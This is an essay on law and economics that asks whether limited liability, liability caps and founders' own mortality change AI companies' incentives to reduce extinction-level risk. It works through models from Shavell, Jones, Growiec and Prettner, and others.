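# Why limited liability may not matter for extinction-level AI outcomes

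## What does limited liability do, and why is it blamed for risk-taking by AI companies?

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders can lose what they invested in it but do not owe its debts. Someone who puts $100 into a company's stock can lose only that $100. If the company owes more than it owns, its creditors divide whatever it has, and the shareholders keep their houses, savings and shares in other companies. For decades the argument over this rule focused on oil tankers, cigarettes and toxic waste. Legal scholars now make the same argument about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They say the owners stand to gain enormously if the technology works, while other people could lose far more in a disaster than the owners can. Some of these scholars include human extinction among the possible disasters.

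### How the prospect of paying damages induces care

The debts that matter here are mostly owed to strangers. A tort is a wrongful injury for which the victim can sue, and damages are the money a court orders the injurer to pay. Economists justify damages by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides on it. Air pollution is the usual example. Simkovic (2018) points out in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* that pollution from a factory makes people ill who neither earn their living from the factory nor use its products. An owner who has to compensate them internalizes the cost, which means bearing it and so taking it into account when deciding.

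Suppose a chemical plant has a 5% chance of a spill that would do $100 million of damage, and a $2 million valve would cut the chance to 1%. The valve prevents $4 million of expected harm (four percentage points of $100 million), so people as a whole are better off with it. An owner who never pays for spills has no financial reason to buy the valve, but one who pays for all the damage would buy it to save $4 million in expected costs, even if no regulator knew that such valves existed.

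This works only if the owner can pay. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens otherwise. Let x be the cost of the care an injurer takes, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm if an accident happens. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimizes

x + p(x) · L

An injurer who pays for all the harm it does minimizes the same sum, so its private interest and the social interest coincide. But no court can collect more than the injurer has. An injurer with assets A, if it cares only about its average return, minimizes

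x + p(x) · min(L, A)

and so treats any harm larger than A as if it were a harm of A. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 regards a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would regard one of $30,000.

If the owner of the chemical plant has total assets of $45 million, the valve saves the owner four percentage points of $45 million, or $1.8 million. It still costs $2 million, so the owner doesn't install it. Shavell found that injurers take more care as their assets increase, and that very poor injurers take none.

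When their losses are capped, people take too little care and also take up activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility compares its profit with the expected loss of only its own $100 million, so the plant can be worth building for the utility even if it leaves the people who live nearby worse off.

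How much the incentive to take care weakens depends on the liability rule. Everything so far assumes strict liability, under which an injurer pays for whatever harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers due, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would call the plant negligent without the valve, fitting the valve frees the owner from liability. Avoiding a 5% chance of losing $45 million is worth $2.25 million, so the owner now buys the valve. With assets of $30 million, the benefit drops to $1.5 million and the owner doesn't buy it, so a negligence rule reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The rule also helps only where a court can say what due care was, which is often disputed for a new technology.

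In theory, an injurer with few assets could even be too careful, because the money it spends on safety is money that victims might have taken anyway, which lowers the effective cost of safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews this literature and notes, following Shavell, that the effect fades as accidents become less likely. It therefore offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

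### Whose money runs out

An injurer with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof. Writers on AI often conflate this with limited liability, but either can occur without the other. An uninsured driver with $5,000 in the bank is judgment-proof despite having no limited liability. Shareholders of a profitable company have limited liability, but they don't need it when the company can pay a $10 million award out of cash.

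When a company's damages exceed its assets, the company is judgment-proof, and limited liability stops the victims from collecting the rest from its shareholders. Without the rule, victims could collect more, but only up to what the shareholders own. Hansmann and Kraakman, who argue against the rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), concede that abolishing it merely pushes the limit back to the point where shareholders themselves go bankrupt. Easterbrook and Fischel, the rule's best-known defenders, likewise observe in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985) that anyone whose assets fall short of the harm they might do is tempted to run excessive risks, so abolition would not end the temptation.

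Suppose a very large company has assets of $0.5 trillion and runs a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected social cost is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. The company can lose only its assets, so its expected private cost is 1% of $0.5 trillion, or $5 billion. A $20 billion safety program that removed the risk would therefore be worth the money for society as a whole but not for the company. If the harm were ten times greater, at $50 trillion, the expected private cost would still be $5 billion.

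If victims could also collect $1 trillion from the shareholders, the expected private cost would rise from $5 billion to $15 billion, which is still less than a third of the $50 billion social cost. Limited liability therefore accounts for $10 billion of the original $45 billion gap. The other $35 billion remains because the company and its shareholders do not have $5 trillion between them. A "liability cap" is the most that an injurer or its owners can be made to pay, whether the limit comes from the law or from their wealth.

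A change in company law might therefore fix the whole problem for the plant with the missing valve, provided the owner is rich. It fixes only part of the problem when harms run into the trillions, and that part shrinks as the harm grows.

### Should shareholders pay for a company's torts?

Easterbrook and Fischel's defense of limited liability starts with investors who own small stakes in many companies. If each shareholder could owe the whole of a company's debts, every additional company an investor held shares in would be another way to lose everything. Sensible investors would hold few shares and watch those companies closely. They would also watch their fellow shareholders, since the poorer the others were, the more of the debt the rich would have to pay. Capital would cost more. Managers would turn down ventures that were risky but worthwhile on average, such as new products, because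 their shareholders could no longer spread their risks. Shares would also be worth different amounts to rich and poor buyers, which would make shares hard to trade and companies hard to take over.

Easterbrook and Fischel reply that most creditors agreed to bear the losses that limited liability leaves with them. A bank that lends to a risky company charges more interest, and workers can ask for higher wages. Easterbrook and Fischel add that if it were useful for shareholders to guarantee more of a company's debts, companies would already arrange this by contract, just as owners of small firms often give such guarantees when they borrow.

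This argument works well for banks but poorly for people who live downstream of a chemical plant, because they had no chance to negotiate a guarantee. Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge that such victims bear a risk without being compensated for it. They reply that companies have reasons to insure, and that weakening limited liability might lose investment worth more than the harm it prevents.

Hansmann and Kraakman accept limited liability toward lenders and oppose it only for torts. They argue that it causes the two problems Shavell described: companies spend too little on precautions, and too much money flows into hazardous industries, where a business can be worth owning even if it does more harm than good overall. Debt makes matters worse because secured lenders collect before tort victims do. A company can also pay out its money and dissolve. Under typical state law, its former shareholders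 are no longer liable three to five years later, but some injuries take longer than that to appear.

Hansmann and Kraakman propose pro rata liability. If damages exceed the company's assets, someone who owns 1% of the shares owes 1% of the shortfall, regardless of how rich the other shareholders are. This greatly weakens the argument from diversification, because a small holding carries only a small share of the liability. Hansmann and Kraakman don't consider the case proved. They think the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish, and that the burden of proof now lies with those who want to keep limited liability.

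There is evidence that companies structure their businesses to take advantage of limited liability. Philip Morris created a holding company to insulate each of its businesses from the others' liabilities. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. The economists Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms multiplied unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, and attributed this mainly to the wish to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the study does not separate independent small firms from subsidiaries of large ones, so it is stronger evidence that companies evade liability than of how they do it.

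In *Against Limited Liability*, the most recent full attack on the rule, the law professor LoPucki (2026) calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes." He objects to parent companies that put a dangerous operation into a subsidiary with hardly any assets, take the profits out as dividends, and abandon the subsidiary if something goes wrong. No general law requires a company to hold a minimum of capital or carry liability insurance, so owners can choose the most they will ever have to pay. Artificial intelligence is first on his list of technologies he expects to make the resulting disasters larger.

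LoPucki also thinks pro rata liability would be unworkable as it stands, because collecting from the shareholders of a large company could take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and risky shares would end up with foreign holders whom American courts cannot reach. He instead proposes a federal statute imposing controller liability, under which whoever actually controlled a company when it committed the wrongful act would owe whatever the company could not pay. Ordinary shareholders would keep their protection, and one lawsuit would usually be enough to collect. LoPucki would extend this liability to people who exercise control without owning shares. He would also require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the jurisdiction of US courts as a condition of doing business in the country, and would shut out those who left a judgment unpaid. The change could be considerable for an AI company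 controlled by a very rich founder, but it would presumably do nothing for a company that nobody controls.

LoPucki cites Simkovic's estimate that businesses pushed $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about 20% of US GDP, to show how much is at stake, but the figure doesn't support that use. Simkovic took it from a tally that the accountant Ralph Estes made in the mid-1990s and adjusted it only for inflation. Estes added up the social costs of all American businesses, with or without limited liability. Nearly half of his total, $1.2 trillion out of $2.6 trillion in 1994 dollars, comes from price-fixing, monopoly and deceptive advertising, and Simkovic himself says that counting monopoly prices stretches the idea of an externality. Much of the rest, such as illness from air pollution, comes partly from solvent companies that no victim has managed to sue.

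Simkovic argues that the liability cap matters even when the company doesn't go bankrupt. Victims and their lawyers settle for less, or never sue, if they expect the suit to bankrupt the defendant before they collect. These effects don't appear in bankruptcy records, and neither Simkovic nor LoPucki can say how large they are.

### The charge against AI companies

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that limited liability encourages AI companies to take risks. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus, or to bring down power grids and financial networks. No AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale, so each company's liability stops at what it can pay, and it has no financial reason to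 reduce the risk of harm beyond that amount.

Competition makes the liability cap more dangerous. The first company to sell a much more capable system may win most of the market, the easiest access to capital and perhaps political influence. While one company puts time and money into safety, a less careful rival can put the same resources into getting ahead. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who had held back on AI and humanoid robots because he feared where they might lead, but then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

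Suppose the company with $0.5 trillion in assets could skip a round of safety work. Skipping would raise its chance of winning a $1 trillion market by two percentage points, but add a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The expected gain is $20 billion. Because the company can lose no more than its assets, its expected damages are only $5 billion, so it skips the work. If it had to pay for the whole harm, its expected damages would be $50 billion and it would do the work. The public gains little from the hurry, because most of the $20 billion would otherwise have gone to a rival. If the rival makes the same calculation, the two may end up with the same chances of winning as before and twice the added risk of disaster.

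Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, once thought that judgment-proofness was the main thing wrong with the industry's incentives, but to his surprise he changed his mind. He asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, many of the startups could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. But he thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if the law required OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. In the standard model, an injurer cares only about the money it has now. The model leaves out future profits, which a bankrupt company forfeits, and everything people want besides money, such as being the one who decides how the technology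 turns out. Trout puts more weight on the race between companies, on safety research whose benefits leak to competitors, and on overconfidence.

His test is easy for the large companies, since $20 billion is a small fraction of one percent of what the pandemic cost. At $5 trillion, every company on his list is judgment-proof. But the point about motives applies at any scale. A founder who believes that the winner of the race will decide humanity's future is not mainly weighing damages, so raising the cap would influence that founder less than Shavell's formula implies. Unlike LoPucki's empty subsidiaries, the leading developers would be unable to pay more because the imaginable harms are so large than because anyone has hidden the money.

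These arguments all concern disasters that leave survivors to seek compensation. Yet Friedman opens with estimates of the risk of extinction. He cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts it above 50%. A few paragraphs later, he says the harm beyond the liability cap falls on "undercompensated victims." This assumes that the victims are alive, that a court can hear them, and that the company's owners still have their other wealth. LoPucki's parent company, too, can walk away only if it survives the disaster. If everyone dies, no owner keeps a fortune while victims go undercompensated, and it is no longer clear what the cap has saved the owner from paying.

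## Why would limited liability stop mattering if everyone died?

Liability rules move money between living people. After a chemical spill, for example, a court makes the company, or its shareholders where the law allows, pay the people downstream. In an extinction-level outcome, all or nearly all humans die, including owners and officials, so nobody is left to order, make or receive a payment. The owner's property may survive, but it is no use to anyone. The owner therefore ends up in the same position with or without limited liability.

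Gabriel Weil, a law professor interviewed by Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, calls harms "practically non-compensable" when the victims cannot sue or cannot collect. He includes extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and damages too large for any company or insurer to pay. When damages are merely too large to pay, the owner may still be alive and rich, but extinction would kill the owner too.

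The same problem arises in securities law. A company selling shares lists the risks it faces, partly to protect itself against lawsuits from investors who lose money, but no investors would be left to sue after human extinction. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (February 2026), Ervine wondered half-seriously whether AI companies would list that risk, and asked "who could sue in an AI extinction scenario?" Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed it that October. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

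### The owner's payoff under each rule

Suppose one person owns an AI company worth $100 billion and has another $50 billion in houses, bonds and other companies' shares. The company might grow to be worth $300 billion, cause a bounded catastrophe with $130 billion in damage, or kill everyone. A bounded catastrophe is a very large harm that leaves survivors, courts and property in place.

| Outcome | Owner with limited liability | Owner with unlimited liability |
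|---|---|---|
| Success | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| Bounded catastrophe | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Extinction | Dead | Dead |

In the bounded catastrophe, the company pays its whole $100 billion under either rule. The other $30 billion falls on the victims if the owner has limited liability, and on the owner otherwise.

Let s, b and e be the chances of success, bounded catastrophe and extinction. Let u(50) be the value the owner puts on being alive with $50 billion, and so on for other sums, and let D be the value the owner puts on dying along with everyone else. The owner's expected payoff is

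limited liability: s · u(350) + b · u(50) + e · D

unlimited liability: s · u(350) + b · u(20) + e · D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves b · [u(50) − u(20)]. The extinction term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, however likely extinction is and however much the owner dreads it. The same holds for other numbers and other liability rules. Pro rata or controller liability would change the middle term but not the extinction term, because damages under either rule are collected only after the event.

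Suppose some safety work would turn one percentage point of extinction risk into one percentage point of success. The work is worth 0.01 · [u(350) − D] to the owner, which does not depend on whether liability is limited. If the work does nothing else, the owner would make the same choice about it under either liability rule. If it also prevents bounded catastrophes, which leave survivors, preventing those gives an owner with unlimited liability an additional reason to do the work.

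The owner may also enjoy several years of wealth before the extinction. According to the cynic's explanation in If Anyone Builds It's web page *Making Sense of the Death Race*, people would build a machine expected to kill them because they think someone else will build it anyway and they might as well get rich first. Those years would add the same value to both lines above, since nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened yet.

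Compulsory insurance doesn't help either. An insurer sets its premium by the claims it expects to pay, and it will never pay a claim for extinction, so that risk adds nothing to the premium. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but that concern applies only to incidents with survivors who could file claims. A government could tax extinction risk in advance, or add punitive damages (damages above the harm the plaintiff suffered) after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. In both cases the owner pays while everyone is still alive, so the proof doesn't apply.

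### No escape is not the same as no externality

Based on these payoffs, limited liability does not directly change what an owner loses in an extinction. People who make this argument often mean one of two further claims, only one of which is right.

Limited liability would stop mattering if everyone died because nobody would escape the loss. Matthew Barnett, who posts online as MatthewJBar, made this point to a critic who had written that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wasn't worried about how the AI race ends because he was having a bunker built. Barnett replied that if AI causes human extinction, Altman dies with everyone else. Even if the bunker worked, Altman would lose countless people he knows, along with the world economy and the freedom to travel. If literally everyone dies, it is true by definition that no owner escapes the loss. If a handful of people survive, the argument also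 has to assume that their property is worthless, which seems safe when there are no courts to enforce a title and hardly anyone to trade with. The argument doesn't apply to disasters that leave owners with a usable fortune.

Owners would lose everything in an extinction, but about eight billion other people would also lose their lives, so an externality remains. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the owners' own losses already give them the right incentive to be careful. A driver who dies in a crash along with four passengers has still killed four other people. Weil grants that destroying the world kills you too, but adds that "you don't feel that as much as killing eight billion people." AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) likewise holds that the personal downside of taking such a risk can be small next to the benefits. A founder's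 fear of death might still be strong enough to make up much of the difference, but that depends on how founders value their own lives and other people's, which company law doesn't determine.

### Governments lose everything too

For bounded catastrophes, there is some reason to prefer that governments rather than companies make the decisions about dangerous AI. Governments might be more careful because they can't escape the losses. A bankrupt company leaves its unpaid damages to others. But if a pandemic kills a tenth of a country's people, the government loses a tenth of its taxpayers and soldiers and has to pay for the hospitals, whether or not a court holds it liable.

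Limited liability lets a company's owner avoid some losses that a government would have to bear, but this difference disappears if everyone dies. The government would lose its territory, people and power, and the owner would also lose everything, with no way to shed any of the loss. There may be other reasons to trust governments more or less than companies with this technology, but the fact that governments bear their own losses isn't one of them here.

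The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh includes this loss in a standard economic formula in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He multiplies the value of each future year by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. The term falls to 0 for a finance ministry just as it does for a shareholder. Leigh doesn't conclude from this that governments will take enough care. A country that pays to make extinction less likely also protects every other country, so each government has reason to hope that the others will pay.

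### Does limited liability pay for the danger?

The proof compares what owners lose once everyone is dead. It treats the probability of extinction, e, as fixed, but e might depend on the liability rule. Easterbrook and Fischel see the main benefit of limited liability as letting companies raise money cheaply from many people who don't watch them closely. If AI companies use that money to buy more chips and build more capable systems before anyone knows how to make them safe, limited liability can raise the risk of extinction without changing what anyone would lose if it happened.

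Suppose a company can raise $120 billion with limited liability and only $100 billion without it. The extra money lets it build a dangerous system a year earlier, which gives safety researchers a year less to prepare and raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 5.5%. In this invented example, limited liability adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, even though it has no effect on the owner's payoff if extinction happens. The effect would be smaller if some of the extra money went to safety research, or if a rival would have built the same system just as early anyway.

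There is good evidence that the cost of capital now affects the pace of AI development. Quartz (2026), citing a study by the Bank for International Settlements, reports that companies paid for early AI development largely out of their own funds, but that their investment plans now depend on debt and complicated financing deals. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, took in $39.1 billion from its operations and put $44.9 billion into capital spending, according to *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Huxiu also found that new borrowing across five large cloud companies had risen from 9% of capital spending to 32%. Oracle was paying 7% to 8% on its bonds, while Alphabet was paying 2.5% to 3.5%, and Huxiu argues that such differences in borrowing costs now set the limit on how much computing power each company can build.

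It is harder to say how much limited liability contributes to the low cost of capital. What a company saves on shares is partly offset by higher interest on its debt. The remaining saving arises because investors don't have to monitor each other's wealth and because harm to strangers goes uncompensated.

The size of that saving also depends on what would replace limited liability. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata rule, someone with $1,000 of that stock would owe about $2,900 toward a $5 trillion shortfall. If the chance of such a disaster is 1%, the expected cost is $29, so an investor who cares only about average returns would pay roughly 3% less for the shares. Anthropic would then have raised perhaps $2.6 billion less than the $91.6 billion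 its offering brought in. That effect is small compared with the 17% rise in the share price on the first day. But a 10% chance of the same disaster would lower the price by nearly 30%, and cautious investors would want a larger discount in either case. Extinction adds nothing to the discount, for the same reason that it adds nothing to an insurance premium.

If any one shareholder could owe the entire shortfall, most funds would presumably refuse to own the stock. Milder rules might also have an all-or-nothing effect. In the model in *Limited Liability and the Development of Capital Markets* (Nosal and Smart, 2007), the choice of liability rule affects what uninformed investors believe about companies, which can create "development traps" in which nobody funds profitable investments. A discount based on average losses would not account for these traps.

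The funding of the two best-known AI developers in 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how exposed they are to such a change. According to reported accounts summarized in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, so it needed outside money to keep going. In early 2026 it put together a $122 billion funding round. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reports that $110 billion of it came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and only about $3 billion from individuals.

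Unlike the small, inattentive investors in the textbook argument, these three can study OpenAI before investing, and Amazon and Nvidia also have computing power and chips to sell. So they might have invested even under a stricter rule. But if any shareholder could owe the full amount, victims would pursue these three first, so they might value limited liability more than anyone. Amazon and Nvidia also have millions of shareholders of their own, who would want to know whether they could be liable for the debts too.

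Anthropic fits the textbook better. In November 2026, it announced that besides the $91.6 billion from its public offering, it had sold about $26 billion of stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). A company formed by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the stock sold to the seven companies carries almost no voting rights (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Experts cited in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) expect that index funds and retirement accounts could soon hold the shares too. So many people probably wouldn't invest so much in a company they can't control if they also had to answer for its debts.

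Yet Anthropic wasn't held back by a lack of cash before the offering. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so the new money probably matters more for what Anthropic can promise to buy next than for what it has built so far.

To get better evidence, researchers could first measure how much more investors would pay for shares with limited liability. A company could sell two kinds of shares, identical except that holders of one kind would owe a pro rata part of any unpaid damages. The difference in price would show how much more the company can raise because of limited liability. Researchers could also study changes in the law, as *Limited Liability in California* does with the state's 1931 change to its rule on shareholder liability, though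 no company of that era could have done trillions of dollars of damage. They would then need to know how many fewer chips AI companies would buy if capital cost more, and how much that would delay their most capable systems.

Even a large effect on share prices might do little to slow development. Alphabet would still have its advertising revenue, very rich founders could use their own money, and governments don't need shareholders. A stricter rule would most slow the companies that rely on outside investors. Its effect on extinction risk would depend on whether those companies are more careful than whoever replaced them.

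## Does a founder who would die too count the full cost of extinction?

An AI founder who causes human extinction would die too, which is a strong personal reason to be careful. In an online debate about the AI race, Matthew Barnett argued that the people pushing AI forward stand to make huge profits if it goes well and to die if it goes badly, so their private incentives already include a large part of what matters to society. He was thinking of executives such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who he thinks mostly want profit and market share. In his view, those gains would hardly justify a much higher chance of extinction.

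Katja Grace, the main author of AI Impacts' page on these incentives, argues instead that most of the cost of extinction falls on people other than the one taking the risk, so someone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for everyone. Weil agrees. In his interview with Filan, he said companies should be as cautious as he would be "if I owned the world" and stood to lose all its value.

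### The risk a selfish founder would accept

Suppose a founder can take a risky step, such as releasing a system before anyone has finished testing it. The step brings a gain worth G if all goes well, and kills everyone with probability p. Let v be the value in dollars that the founder puts on staying alive with the present fortune, and count death as zero. Refusing leaves the founder with v. Going ahead gives v + G with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. A founder who cares only about the average result goes ahead if

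(1 − p) · (v + G) > v

which is the same as

p < G / (G + v)

With a gain of $5 billion and a v of $100 billion, the break-even risk is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The founder would accept a 4% chance of dying for that gain but refuse a 5% chance. So Barnett is right that the prospect of death restrains people, since a founder whose v was zero would accept any risk short of certain death.

The cost to everyone else depends on how much their lives are worth. Economists estimate this using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from people's choices about small risks of death. If people will pay $10,000 each to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use. At that value, the lives of 8.2 billion people are worth $82 quadrillion ($82,000 trillion), and a 4.8% chance of losing them has an expected cost of about $3.9 quadrillion. The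 founder's own expected loss is 4.8% of $100 billion, or $4.8 billion, which is about one part in 800,000 of the loss to everyone together.

The $10 million figure reflects American incomes, and people in poorer countries could not pay as much for safety. But even at $100,000 a life, the expected cost would be $39 trillion, about 8,000 times the founder's share.

Death limits a selfish founder's loss much as bankruptcy limits the loss of Shavell's judgment-proof injurer. The founder ignores any harm beyond their own loss, v, so v is a kind of liability cap. The law can raise an ordinary liability cap by making shareholders or controllers pay, but it can't make anyone lose more than their life and everything they own.

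*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the same result in a model of how people weigh the future. Each person has a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M of dying with everyone else. Someone who cares only about their own consumption multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m) · (1 − M), so the two dangers count equally. A 1% chance of human extinction is as bad to such a founder as a 1% chance of dying alone in a plane crash.

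### What changes the founder's answer

The figures of $5 billion and $100 billion are illustrations, and the figures for real founders could be much higher or lower. An extra $5 billion may mean very little to someone who already has more than they can spend. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a number, γ, to represent how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times their yearly consumption of $40,000.

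With those assumptions, an average American would accept a 10% chance of death to double their consumption permanently if γ is 1, and an 8% chance if γ is 2. Someone who already consumes a thousand times as much would accept a 5% chance if γ is 1, but only 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000, if γ is 2. So a very rich founder with a γ of 2 would accept almost no risk of death for more money.

Founders may not be like that. In slides for a talk called *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) suspect that AI executives and political leaders, judging by their public appearances and careers, have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Neither remark is based on measurement. And if a founder mainly wants power or a place in history,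 as Trout believes some do, G needn't shrink as the fortune grows.

Age matters too, especially to people who hope AI will help them live longer. The break-even formula can use years instead of dollars. A 60-year-old who has 25 years left and expects successful AI to add another 25 breaks even at a 50% risk of immediate death (25/50). A 30-year-old who has 55 years left and expects to gain the same 25 breaks even at 31% (25/80). Those thresholds assume a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If waiting five years would make the technology much safer, even the 60-year-old would probably be better off waiting.

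*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only people who already exist, Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his simplest model, going ahead raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He doesn't call such a risk acceptable, because the model leaves out who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth. The mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, has as much to gain from longer life as many founders do, but in *full speed ahead* he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He notes that his chance of reaching 65 depends on decisions by people like Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

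Very little concern for strangers would be enough to change the founder's decision. Suppose the founder would give up $10 to save a stranger's life. Across 8.2 billion people, that adds $82 billion to v and lowers the acceptable risk from 4.8% to 2.7%. At $1,000 per stranger, the acceptable risk falls to 0.06%. But a founder who cares about strangers also cares about what AI might do for them, which raises G. If the founder expects AI to cure strangers' diseases, altruism may be a reason to go faster.

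In Grace's example, someone is deciding whether to release the largest model yet built and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is large enough to threaten humanity. Cancelling the release would be a huge blow to their career. By the break-even formula, they would release it unless humanity's future matters to them at least 99 times as much as what they would lose by cancelling. Grace supposes that it matters less than ten times as much as their career, so they might release the model even if they care about humanity more than anything else.

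A founder who cares about their descendants loses more in extinction than in an ordinary death, which their children would survive. In Growiec and Prettner's model, births offset individual deaths, so someone who cares about the whole family line and expects it to stay the same size doesn't discount the future for their own risk of an ordinary death, but still discounts it for the full risk of extinction. How much caring about descendants adds to v depends on how far ahead the founder looks. Leigh, in the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, points out that someone who discounts lives at 5% a year would value one life today above 8 billion lives five hundred years from now.

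The break-even risk also depends on when the disaster happens. If the founder receives the $5 billion first and can enjoy it whatever happens later, the break-even risk becomes G/v, or 5% instead of 4.8%. A long delay raises it much more, because an older founder has less life left to lose. If the founder today puts v at only $20 billion for an extinction 25 years away, the break-even risk rises to 25%. AI Impacts suggests that in many scenarios the harm would come decades after the decisions that caused it.

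A founder can also sell shares before any catastrophe happens. When a company risks a catastrophe short of extinction, buyers should pay less for its stock, so a founder who sells early still bears some of the risk. But extinction would make every investment useless to its owner, so the risk of it gives buyers no reason to prefer another company's shares. The founder can therefore sell without a discount for extinction risk, though selling doesn't reduce the founder's own chance of dying.

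### How much risk is worth running for everyone?

The $3.9 quadrillion covers only the cost. The risk could still be worth taking if billions of people gained enough from it. Jones asks what a planner who counted everyone's wellbeing would do if AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but came with a one-time chance of killing everyone. He also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves death rates as well as raising growth, so that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept in each case.

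| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit that even infinite wealth can't raise, so the second column is hardly higher than the first in the lower rows. Longer life doesn't run into that limit, because it adds years in which to enjoy what people already have. Someone who risks death by AI to avoid death by cancer is also exchanging one risk of dying for another.

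Jones's results give Barnett some support. In the simplest version of the model, the size of the population cancels out, because doubling it doubles both the total gain from growth and the number of people who would die. A selfish person with average means and an average gain would accept exactly the same risk as the planner. Our founder's 4.8% is also almost the same as the planner's 4.9% when γ = 2 and health doesn't improve. The $3.9 quadrillion in expected deaths therefore doesn't by itself prove that the founder takes too much risk.

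Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion. They suppose that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a benevolent planner would allow the takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would allow it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with consumption, in the way they consider most fully, the planner would never allow it.

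An acceptable risk of 0.28% seems far too cautious, because the paper places such a high value on life. It measures wellbeing from a bare subsistence level, and its published thresholds fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence. With γ at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, where Jones uses six. At American consumption levels, this values one year of life at about $17 million, more than US regulators assign to a whole life. Replacing 430 with Jones's six and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk to about 16%.

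The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* gives an intermediate estimate, in which it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent. It warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. This makes sense if they ignore future generations, whose existence is also at stake.

### How much is prevention worth?

Besides deciding whether to take a risk, a company can spend money to reduce it, and the amount worth spending is much smaller for the founder than for everyone together. Someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death. Across 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. Our founder, with a v of $100 billion, would pay at most $1 billion for the same reduction.

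Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, turns this into a yearly budget. He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He calls his calculation selfish because it ignores future generations. But it assumes that everyone contributes together and that each person's money reduces the risk for all the others, so it doesn't describe what one selfish person would do alone.

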